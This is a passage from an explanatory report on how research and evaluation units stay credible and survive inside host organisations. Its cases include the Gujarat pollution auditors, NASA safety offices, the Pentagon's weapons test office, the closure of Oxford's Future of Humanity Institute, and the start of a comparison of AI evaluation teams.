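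The reviewer would be right to ask for better evidence, because the case for the unit depends on small differences between probabilities that nobody can observe directly. If the unit reduced the chance of an accident only to 0.6%, it would save an average of $4 million a year, which is less than it costs. A director could also make almost any unit look valuable by exaggerating the original danger. Reviewers can use three substitutes for direct evidence.

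**Near misses** are events that could have led to the accident but did not, such as a dangerous fault that somebody noticed just before a product went on sale. They happen more often than accidents, so a change may show up within a few years. But a new unit will probably find near misses that people used to overlook, so the count may rise while the danger falls. It helps to count separately the faults the unit caught and those that got past it and caused no harm only by luck. The second number should fall if the unit is working, provided people keep looking for such faults as hard as before.

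**Tests with planted faults** measure the unit's ability more directly. Somebody outside the unit puts known faults into the material it checks, without saying where, and counts how many the unit finds. In the example, the unit has to prevent 60% of accidents to reduce the chance of one from 1.0% to 0.4%. Suppose the company plants 50 faults in a year. If the unit catches 60% of them on average, it has about a 94% chance of finding at least 25. If it catches 30%, that chance is about 0.2%. One year of tests can therefore distinguish a good unit from a poor one far better than ten years without an accident.

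The result's usefulness depends on how realistic the planted faults are. Staff may learn to recognise the tester's habits, and nobody may have thought to plant the faults most likely to cause a disaster. The company also needs to include material with no planted faults, since a unit could find every fault by rejecting everything. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before a product reaches customers.

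A record of **changed decisions** shows whether the company acts on what the unit finds. The unit can keep a dated log of what managers planned to do, what it told them and what they did next. If the company delayed a launch to repair a serious fault the unit found, reviewers can examine the fault and judge how much harm it might have done. The log should also include warnings that managers ignored and false alarms, with the cost of the delays they caused. A unit that catches most planted faults but rarely changes a decision may need more authority rather than better researchers.

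## Keeping findings credible when the host controls money and access

A log of changed decisions helps reviewers only if the unit recorded its findings accurately. Outsiders know that people who depend on a manager for their salaries and data have reasons to soften bad news about that manager's work.

### Three ways to shape findings

A host can influence what a unit studies, what it concludes and what it publishes. Companies that sponsor drug trials have the same influence, and Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several ways they might use it, from framing the question and designing the study to reporting only the favourable results. A safeguard against one kind of influence may do nothing about another. For example, a laboratory that can publish everything will not embarrass its host if the host chooses only safe questions.

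| What the host can shape | How it might do so | Safeguard | What the safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the unit studies | Refuse a topic, or fill the year with urgent requests | The unit controls part of its own agenda | Time the host would rather have for its own problems |
| What the unit concludes | Give more work or money to those who write agreeable reports | A budget line that the manager whose work the unit assesses cannot touch | Central money, and less reason for that manager to help |
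| What the unit publishes | Delay, edit or withhold a report | A written right to publish | The host may share fewer secrets, and rivals can read the results |

The charter can give a unit some control of its agenda by letting the host request studies but not veto them. The unit can also keep a list for its reviewers of the studies it proposed but could not do, with the reasons. Researchers may use this freedom to study topics that impress their own profession but help nobody in the host organisation. The effect of such control is hard to measure because studies that were never done leave no results to compare, whereas there is much better evidence about the effect of money.

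### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already included some safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

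A strict auditor could easily lose clients to a lenient one. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably often skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their sample had 473 plants. For two years, about half of these, chosen at random, had their audits under new rules:

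1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

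Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new rules made such false reports about 80% less likely. Under the old rules, auditors' readings were on average 0.30 standard deviations below the backchecks (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The new rules raised auditors' readings by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing 50% to 70% of the gap.

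Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year and reported more truthfully at the plants with the new rules, so they clearly knew how to measure pollution. This result also counts against the view, which Duflo and colleagues cite from earlier research, that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives soon affected what auditors reported.

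About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A research unit whose host ignores its findings can't expect more truthful reports to have the same effect.

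The experiment tested all the changes together, so the effect of central payment alone is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts reinforce each other. Without backchecks, for instance, a plant could still bribe an auditor paid by someone else. They also have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year.

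Each audit cost about 21,000 rupees more under the reform than under the old system, not counting backchecks. The money came from funds the researchers had raised for the study, but a host that copied the arrangement would have to find it every year.

An embedded unit also differs from these auditors because its staff see the people they assess every week and may hope for promotion in the same organisation. Still, a large company's headquarters could choose which team assesses each division, pay that team and have someone else repeat a sample of its work. Even a small sample makes frequent dishonesty risky. If an evaluator distorts ten reports and each has a 20% chance of being checked, the chance that all ten go unchecked is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But a single distorted report has an 80% chance of going unchecked, so the host should always repeat the few assessments that matter most.

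### Sponsors of drug and device studies

Evidence from medicine covers far more research, but nobody assigned the sponsors at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews research comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. The review, done for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, includes 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

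According to posts collected by the tracking service Altmetric, the review's main result was that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60% of independent studies had favourable results, for example, about 76% of industry-sponsored ones would.

Sponsors could have caused this difference by influencing the research. But companies may also pay mainly for trials of products that already look promising, and honest researchers would then get favourable results more often too. Lundh and colleagues concluded that their analyses "suggest the existence of an industry bias" that standard checks on trial quality could not explain. These checks can miss some kinds of influence, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Trials would also pass them if companies had chosen better products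 to test. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, told Medical Xpress that it provided "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The review's more cautious wording seems closer to what a comparison of this kind can support.

Another of the review's results is harder to explain by the choice of products. Conclusions agreed with results 0.83 times as often in industry studies as in other studies (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). A promising drug might produce good results, but it gives researchers no reason to draw conclusions that their results do not support. This finding comes from only six papers, though, and the upper end of the interval is close to 1, which would mean no difference. Lundh and colleagues could not combine the 19 papers that reported on the size of treatment effects, so the review gives a better idea of how often industry studies are favourable than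 of how much they exaggerate.

Contracts give sponsors another way to influence research. Devji and Busse (2017), in *Cochrane in CORR*, note that industry sponsors commonly limit academic authors' independence through publication agreements. An academic can refuse such an agreement and look for another sponsor, but the staff of an embedded unit would usually have to leave their jobs to do the same.

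### Safety staff at NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven crew members. A piece of foam insulation had struck it during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA had received several warnings about how it organised its safety staff. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made the agency set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained linked to the programmes they oversaw. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a headquarters office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work elsewhere still depended on programmes and local centres for money.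 In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended central funding because the safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check, but NASA had still not followed this advice when it lost the shuttle Columbia.

A programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy from a NASA centre. In the Board's words, programmes therefore sustained "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". Overlapping jobs made this worse. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters at important points in the safety process, so he had to independently assess his own activities. The safety staff also had little capacity to do their own analysis, and in meetings they had to argue with people who almost always had more information.

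The Board was explaining a single accident in hindsight, and it also blamed tight budgets, schedule pressure and overconfidence from past success, so we can't conclude that central funding would have saved the crew.

The Board compared NASA with organisations that keep technical checks separate from programme management. One was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that verifies launches for the US Air Force. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launch vehicles with this verification, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. It credited the Aerospace Corporation with greatly reducing engineering errors, but the two groups of launches may also have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets.

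The Board wanted NASA to have an independent technical authority with complete control over requirements and any exceptions to them. It also wanted an independent safety organisation with authority over all levels of safety oversight, as Spaceflight Now reported. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, according to Warwick. On the day the Board published its recommendations, PBS (2003) reported that NASA's head, Sean O'Keefe, had promised to comply fully with them.

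NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center in 2003 to run its own tests and analyses of risky projects, with funding separate from those projects. NASA later gave selected engineering and safety officials formal technical authority outside the programme managers' chain of command. Safety staff could then challenge a programme without depending on it for funding.

The shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the new structure worked, because even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the shuttle would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

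### The Pentagon's weapons test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the US Department of Defense office that oversees tests of new weapons under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over poorly tested weapons.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has unusually strong legal protection. Under the statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for any dismissal. The Director can bring additional weapons programmes under the office's oversight, see any records the job requires, and speak to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's permission. The office is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and the President's budget must list the office's funding separately.

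The statute also makes the Director's annual report hard to suppress, because it must go to Congress and the Secretary at the same time. If the report is classified, Congress must also receive an unclassified version. The Army, Navy and Air Force departments can comment on a draft, but the Director sets the deadline and can issue the report without late comments. This gives the people being assessed a chance to correct mistakes without letting them delay a report indefinitely. Other research units could copy this procedure, and AI companies now negotiate publication terms with outside evaluators too.

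These rules protect the office well from managers of weapons programmes, but less well from the Secretary. On 27 May 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts and to end its contractor support within a week. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found functions that were redundant, non-essential or not required by statute, and that affected the department's ability to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

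GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.) However, a defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) described a cut of more than half from a staff of 94, while opponents in Congress put the earlier number of civilian posts at 126.

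A Director who can choose what to examine still needs enough staff to examine it. The office oversaw 265 weapons programmes in the 2024 financial year and 173 in 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed to this fall, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track for new weapons, although it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them.

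Democrats in Congress replied in a letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They argued that the department had never justified the cuts, and asked for the studies behind the claimed savings. They also quoted GAO's findings that some of the remaining staff had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they did not know. For about two months, staff had no access to a central collection of test data, because a contractor managed it. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls.

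In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior officials agreed with the department that the cuts could get weapons to troops faster, but warned that it risked losing independent oversight. It is too early to know whether either prediction was right. GAO has shown that the office can oversee less than before, but not how many faulty weapons it will miss or how many months the department will save.

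Congress responded in the defence act for the 2026 financial year. It required the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's duties, but did not define "enough". It also allowed the Director to hire help from federally funded research centres. A minimum budget or number of posts would be harder to evade, though it might protect some unnecessary posts.

By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon's weapons testing office had removed its annual reports from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to see them. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses. Critics consider the removal part of an effort to reduce oversight.

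The official's concern is reasonable for future reports, since many harmless details can reveal a weakness when combined. It is a poor reason to withdraw reports that anyone could have copied for years, and POGO, a watchdog group, has already put an archive of them online. Military Times describes online publication as a legal obligation, but the section of law on the Director's duties requires only that Congress receive an unclassified version and doesn't mention a website. A unit that wants the public to read its findings should make sure it has the right to publish them, as well as to send them to its board or legislature.

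### What independence costs

Some managers object that such safeguards make a unit less useful, because people may tell an independent evaluator less, trust it less and ignore its advice. Cost is another long-standing complaint. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011) reports that the Pentagon had asked an independent team to look into concerns that testing added unnecessary requirements, expense and delay, and caused tension with weapons programmes.

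The evidence is most convincing on access. In Kent, as described earlier, the university's researchers learned what they had been missing only from a colleague on the council's payroll. In the Gujarat experiment, however, the new rules made no statistically significant difference to the share of plants that submitted audit reports. About 70% of plants under the rules did so in each year, compared with 74% and then 64% of the others. But plants risked closure if they failed to submit a report, and auditors mainly needed measurements. A unit that relies on engineers sharing their worries informally has more to lose by moving to another building.

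Working closely with a host organisation can create problems of trust as well as solve them. In *Ethical challenges in conducting embedded, long-term research*, Molyneux, Tsofa and colleagues (2017) describe studying health systems from inside. They write that mixing the roles of researcher and participant had important benefits but made it harder to obtain proper consent, manage expectations and keep the trust of several groups at once. A nurse, for example, may not know whether she is talking to a friend or being interviewed. Molyneux and colleagues recommend regular sessions where researchers discuss such dilemmas. They don't compare embedded researchers with more distant ones, so their account doesn't show which group people trust more.

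There is even less evidence that independence reduces influence. Hegseth asserted that the test office's extra functions hindered the fielding of weapons, but critics say the department has published no analysis to support this. The test office's staff linked their influence partly to rank. GAO found that the office's civilian senior executives had put it on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes, and the reorganisation removed most of those posts. At NASA, safety staff worked close to the shuttle programme and depended on it for money, yet had little influence over it.

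A unit can keep its access without depending on the people it assesses. The Aerospace Corporation follows a launch from design until after the flight. It has its own laboratories and analysts, and sends the Air Force a formal letter when it has verified that a vehicle is ready. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered it free of schedule and cost pressure. This arrangement is expensive, and the corporation employed about 3,200 people in 2003. A smaller host could let evaluators work beside its engineers while another office pays and appraises them and decides on their promotion.

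Evaluators could still become too familiar with the work they check. The Board worried about this at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA had placed quality inspectors inside the department that prepared shuttles for flight. A host can move evaluators to a different division every few years, although they will take some of their knowledge with them. Gujarat's old rules limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but false reporting was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors. A host that can make only one of these reforms should therefore probably change who pays the evaluators rather than rotate them.

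## When the host withdraws support

Rules about pay and publication can protect a unit's findings, but they rarely oblige the host to keep the unit. A host that no longer wants a unit can stop filling its posts and wait for staff to leave. The University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) shrank in this way after 2020. It had recently received the largest donation in its faculty's history, so lack of money can't explain why it closed.

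### An institute with money and few local friends

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including what might cause human extinction. That year James Martin, a computing entrepreneur, gave Oxford more than £70 million, and a small part of it funded the institute for three years. Martin also argued for FHI when he visited Oxford, according to the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). Anders Sandberg, who wrote the report, worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed and warns that his account is not unbiased.

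The Oxford Martin School, which grew out of Martin's gift, kept funding FHI after the first three years. But FHI's immediate host was a different part of the university, the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and handled its grants.

From 2005 to 2016, about 60% of FHI's money came from the Martin School, 20% from the insurer Amlin and 20% from private donors. This gives FHI a score of 0.44 on the index of concentration described earlier, close to that of the invented unit with three payers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, then gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew from Bostrom and three researchers at the start to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. But much of the 2018 grant remained unspent because, according to Sandberg, the faculty had too few administrators to process the hiring, and later froze it.

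FHI gave the faculty little that it valued. Bostrom wanted to free his researchers from ordinary academic duties, so they did not have to teach, and he put less and less pressure on them to publish in the usual journals. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". An academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. Both remarks appear in Ough's *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter based largely on interviews with former staff.

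In Emerson's terms, FHI depended heavily on the faculty, which hardly depended on FHI in return. At the University of Illinois, departments with more outside money had more power, but FHI's record grant seems to have brought it none. This may be because every new post and payment made more work for the faculty's administrators, while few of the philosophers had any use for the results.

### From the hiring freeze to the closure

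Martin died in 2013. FHI's best years came afterwards, but it had lost the person who had funded and defended it. Several former staff told Ough that relations with the faculty worsened after a new chair took over in 2018. In 2019, FHI's staff listed the dangers to the institute in a shared document, and many named some version of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze.

The freeze began in 2020 and covered hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Ough attributes it to the university. It occasionally eased after negotiation, but by June 2022 FHI had no more staff than in 2017. The ban on fundraising probably did less harm than the ban on hiring, since FHI already had money it could not spend.

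Ordinary administration also became difficult. One FHI administrator counted 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Jan Kulveit, who led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19, was offered a grant to expand it worldwide. Accepting the grant would have been too difficult for the university, partly because the money would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

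FHI's leaders considered most of the remedies open to a unit in trouble. They discussed hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics or leaving the university. None of these plans succeeded. Staff valued the connection with Oxford, and they suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, for more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was badly received. A donor's support can help a unit, but this donor was asking the vice-chancellor to overrule the faculty that FHI still had to work with every day.

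FHI's largest team, which studied the governance of AI, left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg writes that it did so to escape the faculty's restrictions. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research before relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt had not sent the letter to the faculty, but it reached them anyway, and Bostrom estimated that it set FHI back by about a year.

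In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email he had written in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and forbade him to contact his colleagues. In August a university representative told him that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. During this time, his staff asked the university what would happen to FHI, but it refused to discuss this with them because it was a matter for the director. A unit should therefore have a deputy whom the host has agreed in writing to deal with.

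In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. In March 2024 one researcher learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. FHI closed on 16 April.

FHI's own employment policy had made this easier. Bostrom hired people on contracts of two or three years because it was almost impossible to dismiss anyone at Oxford, and FHI offered an extension to perhaps 30% of them. The policy let him take chances on unusual people. It also let the faculty wait for the researchers' contracts to end, so it never had to dismiss them.

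### What caused the closure

Oxford has published very little about its reasons for closing FHI. In its statement, which Ough prints in full in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution". Bostrom said that the university told him, more specifically, that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Ough notes that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom.

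In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) blames "administrative headwinds" in the faculty. In the more self-critical final report, Sandberg writes that FHI put too little effort into university politics to form a stable relationship with its faculty. He adds that it made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take its messages. It also kept the informal structure of a small group for too long as it grew. He recommends finding "friendly local translators" who understand both sides.

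In the comments on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, two people who had helped to run FHI disagreed about how to divide the blame for its closure. Carrick Flynn, who had written or read the 308 emails, said that FHI "died because Oxford killed it". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there for four years, expected Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship with Oxford to prove the biggest single cause. He said he had partly repaired relations with the faculty and the Martin School in his time, at least temporarily. Flynn and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked there in different years, so both may be describing accurately what they saw.

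Some of FHI's offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly bill. Incidents like these were too minor to justify closing an institute, but they are unlikely to have made the faculty's administrators want to do FHI favours.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
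|---|---|---|
| FHI neglected its relations with the faculty | Sandberg, Cotton-Barratt and Ó hÉigeartaigh all say so, and all worked there | None of them decided to close it |
| The faculty's procedures were too slow for FHI | The 308 emails, the forecasting project and the unspent grant | Nobody has compared FHI with other units in the faculty |
| Oxford lacked the capacity to manage FHI | Bostrom's report of what the university told him | Oxford has not explained why it couldn't use some of FHI's money to add capacity |
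| Bostrom's 1996 email | The university suspended him in the year it decided not to renew the contracts | The freeze began more than two years earlier, and Bostrom says the university denied any connection |
| Jealousy or personal grudges | Impressions of former staff and neighbours | No document or named decision-maker supports it |

The first two explanations have the best evidence, and the problems they describe probably made each other worse. An institute that finds the rules unbearable will be tempted to ignore them, and administrators who keep finding violations will check everything more slowly.

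Oxford does not seem to have objected to the subject. Within four months of the closure, it announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely different staff, and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. Columbia similarly closed Lazarsfeld's Bureau but kept a centre with almost the same purposes.

Ough contrasts FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute that had survived in the same faculty and published widely in journals of philosophy and economics. The Global Priorities Institute reports on its website that it also closed, at the end of July 2025, after seven years, but gives no reason there. Conventional scholarship may still have helped it, but we can no longer use it as an example of how FHI might have saved itself by behaving more like an ordinary department.

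### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served its host much more directly than FHI did. Congress created it in 1972 to explain technical questions to congressional committees, and committee leaders requested most of its studies. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. By 1995 OTA had published about 750 reports.

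Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, and their leaders wanted to show that they would cut Congress's own spending first. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost roughly $20 million a year. Its opponents argued that other organisations could do the same work and that its long studies often arrived too late to affect a vote. Some Republicans had also disliked its sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led an attempt to save it, but Congress ended the funding and OTA closed in September 1995.

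The election had changed who could defend OTA. Democrats had chaired every House committee for 40 years, so most of the House members who had ordered OTA's studies lost their chairmanships at the same time. OTA's balanced board protected it from accusations of serving one party, but gave the new leaders no reason to fund it.

Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so the office's mandate still exists on paper more than 30 years later.

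### The research office of the Environmental Protection Agency

The Office of Research and Development at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) employed about 1,500 people at the start of 2025. Its scientists studied, for example, how pollutants spread and what harm they do. The EPA's regulatory offices used this work when they wrote rules, and state governments used it too.

In July 2025 the EPA announced that it was eliminating the office as part of a reorganisation, which it said would help it carry out its core mission. It expected staff cuts across the whole agency to save about $750 million. It also announced a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions, attached to the office of the Administrator, who heads the EPA. The agency said the new office would put science at the centre of its rule-making and its help for states.

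Democrats in Congress and the EPA staff's union opposed the decision, arguing that it would leave the agency with too little independent science to protect the public. But the Democrats were in the minority, and the union could not set the agency's budget. The research office's closest users were the EPA's regulatory offices, and the agency's new leaders wanted to repeal many environmental rules. Research that helps officials defend a rule is inconvenient when they want to remove it.

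Under the new arrangement, scientists who work closer to the people writing rules may answer their questions faster, as embedded researchers in hospitals often do. But scientists who report through the Administrator's office are also closer to the agency's political leaders than those in a separate research office. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem with the managers of the shuttle programme. To judge the change fairly, an observer would need to know which studies the new office declines to do or publish, as well as how many people it employs.

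FHI had few users inside its host, while OTA and the EPA's research office had many, but all three lost support when the people who controlled their posts or money gained little from keeping them. A director should therefore ask which of the unit's users would still have influence after a change of leadership, and try to help some of the people likely to gain influence from one.

### Engineering Research Centers after federal funding

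The main funding for Engineering Research Centers is temporary by design. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has supported these university centres since 1985, normally for about ten years each. It calls the end of its core award "graduation".

Roughly four in five of the centres continued after the award ended, according to the NSF's own follow-up surveys. They replaced the award mainly with project grants from federal agencies, money from companies and some help from their universities. That is a much better record than the three cases above might suggest, but a centre can keep its name and have far less money than before. The survivors also began with advantages, because the NSF had chosen them in a competition and reviewed them repeatedly.

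Work that no single sponsor wanted to fund was the hardest to keep. A company may pay for research on a new sensor, but it has less reason to pay for school visits or for the planning needed to connect one university's sensor with another's software. Centres that relied more on project money therefore tended to lose some of their education programmes and long-range joint research.

Bozeman and Boardman (2003), in *Managing the New Multipurpose, Multidiscipline University Research Centers*, interviewed directors of NSF Engineering Research Centers and similar organisations, and found that the funding agency's requirements strongly shaped each centre's purpose and management. When the agency stops funding a centre, some of the centre's activities are no longer required by anyone.

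Bozeman and Boardman also found that centres ran most smoothly when one person directed the research and another handled administration. FHI discussed this arrangement only when it was already in serious trouble. Bozeman and Boardman advise against assuming that a large centre should always report to a more senior official, because a university's history and culture predicted success better than the logic of the organisation chart. A move to Physics might therefore have helped FHI if the physicists had wanted it, but a new place on Oxford's organisation chart alone would not have been enough.

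A centre with a known end date has a great advantage over FHI because it can start looking for other funding years ahead, while its staff are still there and its funder still speaks well of it.

### Warning signs

Losing a sponsor may do no immediate harm, as FHI's growth after Martin's death shows. The unit is in danger later, when somebody proposes a cut and nobody senior objects. It should look for a second sponsor while the first is still in post, preferably in the office that controls its contracts. If the sponsor has already gone, the director should meet the successor before the next budget round and ask what that person needs.

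**The host freezes posts.** A freeze shrinks a unit quickly when its people have short contracts. If a unit has 30 staff on three-year contracts, ten of which end each year, a freeze on hiring and renewals would leave 20 people after one year, ten after two and none after three. In practice the unit may fail sooner, because the people with the best prospects elsewhere leave first. The director should ask at once, in writing, why the host has imposed the freeze, when it will end and whether it covers other units. If the host gives no clear answer within a few months, the unit should start preparing to move while it still has a team that another organisation would want.

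**The unit gets a new reporting line.** The director should find out who will appraise the staff, approve their studies and see their reports before publication. Changing host may be the best way to keep the findings credible if the new manager is responsible for the work the unit assesses and the host refuses to protect the unit's budget and right to publish.

**The host narrows the unit's remit.** Hosts often do this by asking for more "applied" or "core" work. Sometimes they are right, because researchers can drift far from what the host needs. But a unit that can no longer choose any of its own questions has become a service department, and it may as well decide whether it wants to be one. When AI companies disbanded their safety teams, they sometimes moved the staff into product groups, where researchers can keep their jobs but lose their original task.

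Several of these signs in succession, with no explanation, are much more worrying than one alone. Hosts freeze posts when money is short and reorganise for many reasons, so a single sign doesn't mean that a host intends to close a unit.

### Four ways to respond

| Choice | Access | Staff | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair relations | The unit keeps its data and contacts | Senior people give up research time, and others may leave during long talks | Files stay where they are |
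| Change host | The old host may keep its data, and the unit must build new contacts | Some people may not fit the new host's pay scales or hiring rules | Both hosts must agree what moves |
| Spin off | The unit loses its inside position and the host's name, unless a contract preserves some access | People lose the host's job security, and the unit must hire its own administrators | The unit needs written rights to its data, publications and website |
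| Close in order | Access ends on a known date | Everyone loses their post but has time to find another | The unit can archive its work properly |

Repairing relations with the host is easiest if the unit starts early. Ó hÉigeartaigh's partial success at FHI shows that one administrator can improve relations, but the improvement did not last. A unit should follow the harmless rules without complaint, so that the host is more willing to listen when it asks for an exception that matters. It should also consider the strain on its own people. One FHI administrator worked up to 22 hours a day for weeks, and Flynn, who admired her, warned others not to do the same.

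A unit can change hosts only if a new host will take it and, usually, the old one cooperates. Its director should get a firm offer before telling the old host that the unit wants to leave, and ask who must sign the transfer of grants and contracts.

Spinning off can restore the freedom to hire and raise money. The Centre for the Governance of AI did well after leaving Oxford, as the Behavioural Insights Team did after leaving the Cabinet Office, and the AI evaluator METR also began inside another organisation. People remember successes like these, so we can learn little from them about how often spin-offs fail. All three had outside customers or donors. A unit that depends on its host's confidential data would have much less to take with it.

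An orderly closure can save staff years of frustration. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He and others had apparently begun preparing something else before FHI closed. A commenter on Pablo's post found that the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where Bostrom now listed himself as principal researcher, had registered as a company in August 2023. Some of FHI's other researchers later worked together again at Forethought, a non-profit in Oxford with no tie to the university.

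A unit needs to look after its records long before any closure. In 2019, FHI's staff worried that too much of their research sat in private documents that nobody else could use. In 2022, two years before it closed, the institute lost the ability to update its own website. Even so, its successor website links to its papers and to old copies of its pages, and Oxford's research archive holds the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), deposited four days before the institute closed. A unit that already has permission to keep copies of its reports somewhere the host doesn't control, and does so, won't have to negotiate for them in its last week.

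## AI evaluation teams employed by governments and AI companies

Governments and AI companies both employ in-house evaluation teams to test advanced AI models, often before public release. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do this for their governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have teams that test their own models.

An AI company's evaluation team relies on its employer for both salaries and access to models. A government team relies on ministers or Congress for salaries and on agreements with companies for access to their models, so it could lose either its funding or its access.

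| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | A company's release testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate | Ministers, without a statute | The Commerce Department, without a statute | Executives, through a published safety policy |
| Who pays | Its department, on a plan that runs to 2030 | Congress, one year at a time | The company |
| What service it does | Tests for ministers and developers, and free testing software | Tests for security officials and developers, and advice to agencies that buy AI | Results the company needs before a launch |
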